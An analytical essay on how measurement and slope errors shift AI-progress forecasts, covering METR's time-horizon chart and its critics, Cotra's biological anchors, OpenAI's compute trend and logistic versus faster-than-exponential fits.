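Anyone who takes a date from one of these charts needs to know how far off it could be, but a logarithmic axis makes errors hard to see. On a chart 90 millimetres high that spans ten orders of magnitude, each order of magnitude takes up 9 millimetres. A value that is three times too high sits only about 4 millimetres above its correct place, because the logarithm of 3 is 0.48. An error of that size could mean paying for three data centres instead of one.

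Forecasters often support a trendline with its R², the share of the variation in the plotted points that the line accounts for. On a logarithmic chart, R² depends heavily on how many orders of magnitude the data cover. Suppose a quantity grows tenfold every year for ten years, from 1 to 10 billion. Measurement errors put the eleven yearly points alternately at three times and one third of their true values. A line fitted to the logarithms has an R² of 0.98, even though the last point is at 30 billion instead of 10 billion. If the quantity grows steadily from 1 to only 100 over the same period, with the same errors, R² falls to 0.64. The typical factor by which points miss the line is more informative, and it is about three in both cases.

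### What an error does to the date

The line log₁₀ y = a + bt reaches a level Y when t = (log₁₀ Y − a) / b. If either the starting level or the target is wrong by k OOMs, the crossing date therefore moves by

k / b years

where b is the slope in OOMs a year. The table compares Aschenbrenner's pace for effective compute with Moore's law at one doubling every two years.

| Error in the level | k | Shift at 1 OOM a year | Shift at 0.15 OOM a year (Moore's law) |
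|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.48 | 6 months | 3.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 | 1 year | 6.6 years |
| 100 times | 2 | 2 years | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 3 | 3 years | 19.9 years |

The best defence of counting orders of magnitude (OOMs) is that when growth is steep, even a large error in the estimated level moves the forecast date only slightly. Kurzweil gave essentially the same defence of his brain estimate. If Aschenbrenner's figure for GPT-4's training compute were three times too high, his date would move by only about six months. But steep growth also makes it harder to forecast the level on a given date, because a timing error of one year makes the forecast wrong by a factor of ten.

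An error in the slope matters more, as it did for Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates. If the target is G OOMs above the present level and the slope is b OOMs a year, the wait is G / b years. A target 5 OOMs away takes five years at 1 OOM a year, ten years at half that pace and 3.3 years at one and a half times that pace. So if the slope could be off by the same amount in either direction, the date could be later than predicted by more than it could be earlier. Ho and colleagues' confidence interval for algorithmic progress was 0.26 to 0.72 OOM a year. If physical compute adds another 0.5 OOM a year, a gain of 5 OOMs would take 4.1 years at the top of that interval and 6.6 at the bottom.

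The formula k / b still holds for the level that AGI requires, but informed guesses about that level differ by many OOMs, so k can be very large. If growth slows, the same error shifts the crossing date by more years. Suppose again that growth falls from 1 OOM a year to a quarter of an OOM after 2031. If the target is 2 OOMs higher than expected, a crossing due at the end of 2029 comes two years late, but one due at the end of 2031 comes eight years late.

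### How METR builds its chart

METR's time-horizon chart is probably the best-known straight line in the current debate, and METR publishes error bars for its points. The chart plots task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, against each model's release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages their logarithms, so one very slow attempt has less effect. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. AI agents then attempt each task six times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR updates the chart.

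For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The exponent β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR plots h for each model on a logarithmic axis and fits a straight line through the points for the leading models.

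A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents usually finish much faster, and a model with that horizon may still fail at some two-hour tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The choice of success rate

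METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter because success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 in the formula gives h / 4^(1/β), so the gap between the two horizons depends on β. Two invented models with the same 50 per cent horizon can look very different at higher success rates:

| Success rate | Horizon with a steep curve (β = 1) | Horizon with a flatter curve (β = 0.6) |
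|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 7 seconds |

For the model with the steep curve, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, two doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, the 80 per cent line reaches any given task length eight months later. A requirement of 99 per cent would add more than two years. One of the METR paper's main authors wrote, in a note on the chart's limitations, that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98 per cent to be worth automating.

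The bottom rows of the table are calculations that nobody can yet check against real models. By the note's estimate, measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty. Even the 80 per cent horizon depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve, because a single exponent has to fit both short and long tasks. When a model improves at very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80 per cent horizon can fall, even though the model has not become worse at anything. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have risen at similar rates.

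### Wide intervals and few long tasks

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the estimate on many random samples of the tasks. METR gives the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports the one for its successor, Opus 4.6. The last column of the table shows how long the trend takes to rise from the bottom of each interval to the top.

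| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Top divided by bottom | Time at one doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | 13 | 15 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 6.5 | 11 months |

These intervals are very wide estimates of what a model can do, and a manager could not use them to decide whether to give Opus 4.6 a five-hour job or a 66-hour one. But the trend is so steep that even a thirteenfold interval corresponds to only 15 months of progress.

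When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the model's narrower interval does not mean that METR measured it better. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and longer ones that it cannot. Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which Lee says made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

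Long tasks were already scarce in the original suite. Of its roughly 170 tasks, 66 took people 30 seconds or less and only 14 took between one and four hours. Most of the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, so solving one or two more tasks could move a model noticeably up the chart. METR had also published descriptions of many tasks, so a developer could raise a model's horizon, intentionally or not, by training it on similar ones. That possibility is a reason to distrust small differences between models. It is a weaker objection to the trend, because METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons themselves differed.

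In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. In March it corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. If horizons double every four months, a 20 per cent reduction equals about 1.3 months of progress.

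METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a horizon of about one working week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow almost exactly tenfold a year, so a threefold error in one of them would again equal about six months of growth.

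### Why the slope matters more than any one model

According to METR's note, it is unclear whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The note argues that the important results were the long-run slope and the date when the line reaches one working month, about 167 hours.

The projected date depends more on the choice of slope than on a twofold error in the starting point. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes when METR added it to the chart in April 2025, which is 6.5 doublings short of a working month. A line from o3 reaches a working month in early 2029 if the horizon doubles every seven months, and in mid-2027, about twenty months earlier, if it doubles every four. If o3's true horizon was only half as long, the first date would be seven months later and the second four months later.

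Forecasters who let the slope change over time can reach an even wider range of dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model in which one parameter sets how quickly successive doublings become harder or easier. METR points out in a note that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast for the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to settle its value. Whether METR's trend has already bent therefore matters more than where the latest model falls.

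### How good are the human times?

The bootstrap intervals account for the choice of tasks, but they treat the human times as exact. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that those times are the weakest part of the chart. METR recruited its human testers mainly through its staff's professional network and obtained about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most of them could earn more by working slowly. On a set of problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside testers.

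This last comparison partly reflects familiarity with the code. METR presents its times as those of a newcomer with little context, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. The comparison still shows that a five-hour task on the chart is not equivalent to five hours of an experienced employee's work.

If every human completion time were too long by the same factor, the forecast date would shift only modestly. Even an eighteenfold error would delay it by about four doublings, or 17 months at one doubling every four months. Witkin anticipated this defence and denied that the errors are uniform. Specialists might do the long tasks much faster than METR's testers but the short ones hardly any faster, in which case the true line would be flatter. He also estimated that as many as two thirds of the tasks in the main part of the suite carried some risk that models had seen them, or their solutions,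 in training. Such exposure would have raised scores unevenly.

METR replies in a note that its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so an error that grows with length would not change the doubling time much. If the human times are right for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, with a steady increase in between, then the four orders of magnitude of measured task length are only three of specialist time. A doubling time of seven months would then become 9.3 months. That difference matters for forecasting, but it is far too small to support Witkin's conclusion that nobody can draw anything meaningful from the chart.

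ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, put numbers on the missing uncertainty:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% longer |

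The uncertainty in the human times, which Witkin had expected to be enormous, adds little to the confidence intervals METR already reports. That calculation uses METR's own testers, however, so it cannot show how a different group would have performed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true line would be steeper, the opposite of what Witkin suspects. METR's note also includes a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times. If those estimates are systematically wrong, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. This is the most serious objection because the faster recent slope depends on those tasks.

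The scale may also be uneven. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs from 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps have the same height on the chart.

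By METR's estimates as Lee reports them, the time horizon of the leading models rose from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, and then to about 6 hours within another year. If Fithian is right, the first increase was easier even though it took longer, so the chart may understate how much progress accelerated.

Critics also dispute whether task length measures ability, which would remain in question even if every interval on the chart were narrow. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejects human time as a scale of difficulty. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google on how much less AI achieves in everyday work.

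### One misjudged rate: the biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast that also counted OOMs of effective compute. To estimate how much compute AGI would need, she used several biological comparisons, or anchors, such as the computing done by a human brain or by all animal brains in evolutionary history. She then calculated when effective compute would reach a weighted average of the resulting estimates. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

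Most forecasts in the debate now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander examined what had gone wrong with Cotra's model. Much of the criticism had focused on the anchors, but the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Cotra's largest mistake was in the growth rate, and Tom Davidson repeated it when he updated her model in 2023.

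| | Cotra and Davidson | Later figures from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| Yearly growth of effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| The same growth in OOMs a year | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Years needed to gain 12 OOMs | 22 | 12 |

Alexander says the forecast had to cover roughly twelve OOMs. The last row is straight-line arithmetic. The real models are more complicated, but their dates shift in the same way when the inputs change. Davidson's version gave a median date of 2043, and John Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch's figures into it.

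Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading program of 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a fixed test. If she had kept the 16-month figure, the 12 OOMs would have taken about 18 years, so her adjustment explains a little over a third of the ten-year gap. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

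The retrospective shows how much one input, the rate of algorithmic progress, can affect the forecast. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. The retrospective cannot show that 2030 is right, because AGI has not arrived and Alexander could compare the corrected date only with current opinion. Epoch's rate for algorithms is also an inference.

Cotra also let readers change her assumptions, yet her published forecast gave AGI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by today's median date. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for treating quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of ranges. With a wide enough range, the forecast would have given more weight to both early and late dates. Correcting the rate in Cotra's model brought the date forward, although people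 who point to the uncertainty in such forecasts often assume that AGI will come later than the line implies.

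## What happens when the growth rate changes?

Cotra set her rate of algorithmic progress too low from the start. Even a correctly measured rate can later change. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold every year.

The line ran from AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017. OpenAI counted compute in petaflop/s-days. One of these is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. AlexNet took 0.0058 of them and AlphaGo Zero about 300,000 times as many, so AlphaGo Zero used

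0.0058 × 300,000 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ operations

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every 3.4 months over that period would multiply compute by about 570,000 (about 19 doublings), which puts the line at 8.5 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵, so the line was too high by a factor of more than 4,000. Compute had grown about 130-fold since AlphaGo Zero, doubling about every nine months.

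Training compute fell below the line well before GPT-4. When GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, the line predicted about 550 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, according to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov.

The most likely reason for the slowdown is cost. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 had cost less than $10 million. If it cost $5 million and the price of computing halved every two years, hardware that kept up with the line until March 2023 would have cost about $440 billion. Aschenbrenner estimated that the cluster that trained GPT-4 cost about $500 million. Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, within two months of OpenAI's analysis, that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI also expected cost to end the trend eventually, but it thought the trend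 could continue for "several more years" and advised against being confident that it would stop soon.

### The same history with other slopes

OpenAI's straight line already covered several different periods. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight graphics chips. From 2014 to 2016 the largest used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. After 2016, new training methods and specialised chips made larger training runs worthwhile. The slope looked steady because researchers found a new way to use more chips each time.

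*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) divides 123 notable systems from 1952 onwards into eras. The table gives the paper's doubling times for different periods and groups of models, and what each would mean if it lasted five years.

| Period and models | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all models | 21.3 months | 7-fold |
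| 2010–2022, all but the largest models | 5.7 months | 1,500-fold |
| September 2012–December 2017, all models | 3.7 months | 76,000-fold |
| September 2015–2022, the largest models only | 9.9 months | 67-fold |

The third row covers OpenAI's period and nearly reproduces its result. OpenAI had described those years correctly, and its number stopped applying soon afterwards.

The last row depends on a judgement about which models belong together. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the unusually large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that selected them, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. A few models can also strongly affect the trend. AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master used far more compute than anything before them, so they make the trend look steep if they come at the end of the series, as they did for OpenAI, and shallow if they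 come near the beginning. Among the models that set new records from 2016 to 2022, leaving out these two raises the R² of the fitted line from 0.66 to 0.93.

The slower rate was also a risky forecast. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to the largest models was at 8 × 10²³ operations in early 2022. Extending it to March 2023 gives 2 × 10²⁴, a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI later recommended assuming growth of 4 to 5 times a year, a doubling every five or six months, but by then its data included GPT-4.

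### Why an early logistic curve looks exponential

A trend can also slow down gradually, as a logistic curve does. The two formulas are

exponential: E = K × e^(r(t − m))

logistic: L = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here r is the early growth rate, K is the ceiling of the logistic curve and m is the time of its inflection point, when it reaches half its ceiling. Long before m, the two curves are almost identical. Their ratio is E / L = 1 + E / K, so the gap depends only on the size of the exponential relative to the ceiling. The table shows the gap on a logarithmic chart where each factor of ten takes up 9 millimetres.

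| Logistic curve | Exponential at the same time | Gap on the chart | Growth rate of the logistic, compared with its early rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the ceiling | 1.01% | 0.04 mm | 99% |
| 10% | 11% | 0.4 mm | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 2.7 mm | 50% |
| 90% | 900% | 9 mm | 10% |

When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential curve it initially followed is 11 per cent higher, a gap far smaller than the error in most measurements of AI. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. A single measurement that could be wrong by a factor of three would not distinguish the curves until the logistic had passed two thirds of its ceiling. Growth can also slow quickly, since a logistic quantity that doubles every four months at first goes from a tenth of its ceiling to half in about 13 months.

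The last column suggests that plotting the growth rate against the level reached is a better test than comparing the curves themselves. An exponential gives a flat line, and a logistic curve gives a line that falls steadily to zero at the ceiling. To see the fall, a forecaster needs several accurate measurements beyond about a third of the ceiling, or an independent way to work out the ceiling. An epidemiologist can work it out by counting the people who have not yet caught a disease, but nobody can make a similar count for the abilities of AI systems.

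The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025) fitted a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. It assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and estimated when scores would reach 1.5, its figure for the best human. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal refitted the curve without fixing the ceiling, and the result implied that AI systems had already almost reached their maximum score. titotal did not believe this result, and pointed out that with an assumed ceiling of 1.4, scores would never have reached 1.5.

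### Has METR's line already begun to level off?

Most of the recent curve-fitting has used METR's time horizons. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR had reported that such a fit put the inflection point far in the future.

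Part of the disagreement comes from how each side measured the fit. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for an early model and a late one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves. Suppose a curve misses a horizon of 160 minutes by 10 per cent, or 16 minutes, and gives GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes instead of 4, an error of 4 minutes. By their method the first error counts 16 times as much as the second. The newest models therefore largely determine the curve, and a few months of roughly equal gains in minutes are enough to bend it.

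Ge and colleagues' logistic curve has a squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledged that the two are not directly comparable. METR did not choose its exponential to minimise that error, and the logistic curve has an extra parameter.

The fit also implies a ceiling that AI models soon passed. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the fit places in mid-2025. The leading models then had horizons of about two hours, so the ceiling was roughly four hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and even the low end of the confidence interval was 5 hours. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander put the paper first in a list of plateaus that forecasters had announced too early.

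Ge and colleagues had a second argument, which this failure weakens less. They treated a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and its skill at reasoning, each following its own logistic curve. They estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. They proved that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves can keep growing until the last one flattens, much as Kurzweil's successive technologies did, and concluded that continued exponential growth requires new breakthroughs. This is a plausible explanation of how a smooth line could depend on new inventions.

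However, their theorem does not explain why growth sped up in 2024. In the theorem, every component is present from the start, and the growth rate of the components' product can only fall. The speed-up has to come from a separate term in their regression that includes reasoning only for models trained to do it.

The preprint treated continuing exponential improvement as also plausible and offered an alternative, not a rigorous forecast. The 2026 ICML conference version has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which the fit does not justify.

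### Curves that grow faster than exponentially

Other analysts have asked whether METR's line bends upwards. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a forum post, fitted four curves to METR's newer data and found that they all fit it about equally well. The table shows when AI would reach a horizon of one month on each curve, and one of 125 years, a level some forecasters associate with fully automated coding.

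| Shape of the trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The forecasts from the three rising curves differ by ten months for the nearer target and by two and a half years for the more distant one. The choice of curve matters more the further a forecaster extends it. A METR researcher replied to the post that the organisation had data back to 2019, and guessed that the exponential and a slightly faster curve would fit the full history best. The post's author refitted the models with the older data and still could not tell which fit best.

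*AI 2027* used a curve that makes this choice especially important. Its forecasters gave 40 to 45 per cent probability to growth in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. They started with a horizon of 15 minutes, at an 80 per cent success rate, and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

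The first ten doublings take 29 months and the next ten take 10. The infinitely many doublings after those take another five and a half months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so, as titotal noted, a model with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day.

titotal also showed how little the past data could say about this shape. Two curves with three parameters each fitted METR's eleven data points almost equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

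The forecasters also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, and they applied this assumption to every scenario, so even their "exponential" option grew faster than an exponential. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research was already about 66 per cent faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 per cent.

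The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). It agreed that many curves fit the same data and attributed most of its model's mismatch with the past to a bug. Fixing that bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. After all the fixes and improvements that followed criticism from titotal and another reader, the median under one forecaster's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

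The group still defended the idea of faster-than-exponential growth, and said it should have given the idea more weight. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. It also argued that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can do year-long projects needs to learn little more to do two-year ones.

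When its forecasters published the model, they noted a weakness in the first argument, that METR scores success in absolute terms. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so an AI could beat them at every length and still have a finite horizon. Even if the argument is right about where the curve ends up, it does not establish when the curve starts to steepen, or how sharply. METR (2026) called it a good argument despite the lack of data on that question. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that replacing the default shape in the AI Futures Project's later model with a plain exponential moves the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

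### The speed-up of 2024

Two widely used measures of AI ability have grown faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at about 15 points a year.

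Chance is not a good explanation for all of the change in METR's doubling time. Over two years, a doubling time of 196 days gives 13-fold growth, and one of 89 days gives almost 300-fold. That difference of about 22-fold is larger than the full width of METR's confidence interval for any recent model. But chance could easily affect the exact rate, because starting a new line where a finished series seems to steepen tends to give too steep a slope.

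METR's March 2026 correction explains little of the change. It lowered recent horizons more than earlier ones, but even if it had cut the newest model's horizon by the full 20 per cent and left the oldest model's unchanged, the doubling time would rise only from 89 days to about 93. METR warns in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the results are becoming more sensitive to analytic choices as AI models solve more of the tasks.

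Part of the acceleration could come from METR's scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a small improvement in ability moves a model far up the chart in that range. The leading models crossed it between 2023 and 2024. Growth did not slow once they passed 30 minutes, as it should have if the scale were the main cause.

Release dates may have exaggerated the speed-up too. titotal repeats a rumour that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, while xAI waited only about a month with Grok 3. If the usual delay fell by six months over two years, 30 months of progress would appear on the chart as 24. A measured doubling time of 89 days would then correspond to an actual doubling time of 111 days. titotal is cautious about this, because OpenAI probably improved GPT-4 during those seven months.

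This leaves a strong case that AI development really changed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. Epoch AI dates the break five months earlier, but an estimate based on a few leading models could easily be off by that much.

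The two measures support each other less than it seems, because both rely largely on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Those tasks are also the easiest to use for this kind of training, so both measures could have started rising faster without any speedup in progress on work that is harder to check.

A real change in the growth rate may still be temporary. METR suggested in its original paper that training models to act as agents might give a one-time boost, after which growth would slow. The time horizons measured since then make a very brief boost unlikely, but two years of data cannot show whether the faster rate will last a decade.

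### What could bend the line?

A chart of past compute growth does not show how that growth was paid for. Suppose that spending on the largest training runs triples every year and the price of computing halves every two years. Compute then grows about 4.2-fold a year (3 × 1.41), which is within Epoch AI's range. If the leading project starts at 0.01 per cent of world output and the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, the project's share would reach 1 per cent after a little over four years and 100 per cent in less than nine.

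Spending has to stop growing faster than the economy long before then. After that, compute in this example grows by a factor of only 1.03 × 1.41, or about 1.46, a year, and its doubling time rises from under six months to about 22 months. This almost exactly reverses the change Sevilla and colleagues found around 2010, when the doubling time fell from 21.3 months to 5.7. A chart would show a straight line until the year growth slowed. Aschenbrenner expected a slowdown of this kind after the early 2030s.

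Companies could also decide that the next step isn't worth the money. Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. He says the last type of engine had reached its limit, and nobody had enough reason to develop a better one.

Shortages of chips or electricity can slow growth even if the money is available. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading machine of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. If the leading machine's demand then doubled every year, it would reach 144 gigawatts by June 2034. A company can raise its budget in a few weeks, but power stations and chip factories take years to build. The shortage of training text that worried Aschenbrenner could bend the line on a chart of ability while the compute line stayed straight.

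The move from pretraining to reinforcement learning can make the line steeper or flatter. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, used nearly all of the training compute for years. If reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of the pretraining compute and grows tenfold a year, it adds little to total compute in the first year and matches the original pretraining run after two. From then on, it can grow tenfold only if total spending grows nearly as fast. A company can therefore scale up a small input very quickly, and ability may rise faster than total compute, but only for a while.

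Developers can also use more compute for inference (running a finished model) so that the model reasons for longer about each question. A chart of training compute does not include this. A company pays for a training run once, but if a model reasons ten times as long, every answer costs about ten times as much.

Forecasters who do not trust any model of these limits can use a rule of thumb. Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, by which a trend that nobody understands will probably last about as long again as it already has. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019 and gets a median of seven more years, with a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two. But his rule measures a trend's age from the last time the trend changed. The current, faster growth began in April 2024, two and a half years before October 2026, so the same calculation gives a 44 per cent chance that growth at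 this rate ends by October 2028.

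## What do the axis labels measure?

To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster who knows exactly how fast effective compute will grow must also know how much of it AGI requires. On the main chart in *Situational Awareness*, that amount comes from the labels beside the compute axis, which run from preschooler to automated AI researcher.

Aschenbrenner put the three school labels level with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, so they match the compute axis because he placed them there. Only the researcher is a forecast. For that label to be at the right height, ability has to follow a straight line on a log-x chart:

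ability = a + c × log₁₀(effective compute)

Each order of magnitude (OOM) then adds the same amount of ability, c. The stages of schooling must also be evenly spaced on this scale, or someone must know how unevenly. By Aschenbrenner's estimates, the two steps from preschooler to high-schooler took 4.5 to 6 OOMs. If they took 5, each step took 2.5, and the date for the researcher depends on how many such steps separate a clever pupil from a professional:

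| Steps from high-schooler to AI researcher | OOMs needed after GPT-4 | Date at 1 OOM a year from March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | September 2025 |
| 2 | 5 | March 2028 |
| 4 | 10 | March 2033 |

Aschenbrenner assumed a jump as large as the last one, which is the middle row. He also remarked that AI was progressing at about three times the pace of a child, which suggests why two steps might seem right. If a preschooler is 4 and a high-schooler 17, AI aged 13 years in four. Another 13 years would make it 30, old enough to have a doctorate and a research job. But the next 5 OOMs after that would only make it 43, which does not fit the superintelligence he expected to follow AGI. People also change much less between 17 and 30 than between 4 and 17. A researcher differs from a gifted pupil mainly in knowledge and practice, and a model trained on most of the internet may need to gain less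 knowledge than the pupil but get more practice.

### How the models got their labels

Aschenbrenner judged GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 on different kinds of evidence. GPT-2 could barely count to five, and its summaries of articles were hardly better than three sentences picked at random. He called it a preschooler because it could sometimes write a coherent paragraph, which would be impressive for a preschooler. He also judged GPT-3 by impression, based on its simple poems, basic arithmetic and grammar corrections. For GPT-4, he cited the SAT and other school exams, on which it beat the vast majority of high-school students. Impressions and exam results can rank the models but can't measure how far apart they are.

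Other tests in the same chapter would have suggested different labels. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, a computer science PhD student who disliked mathematics scored about 40 per cent and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90. The best models of 2024 scored over 90. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60 per cent. PhDs scored about 80 per cent in their own field and barely above chance in other fields, even after half an hour with Google. Yet METR put GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes. For models of that generation, these three results would suggest the labels "Olympiad gold medallist", "fairly good graduate student" and "assistant who cannot be left alone for long" respectively.

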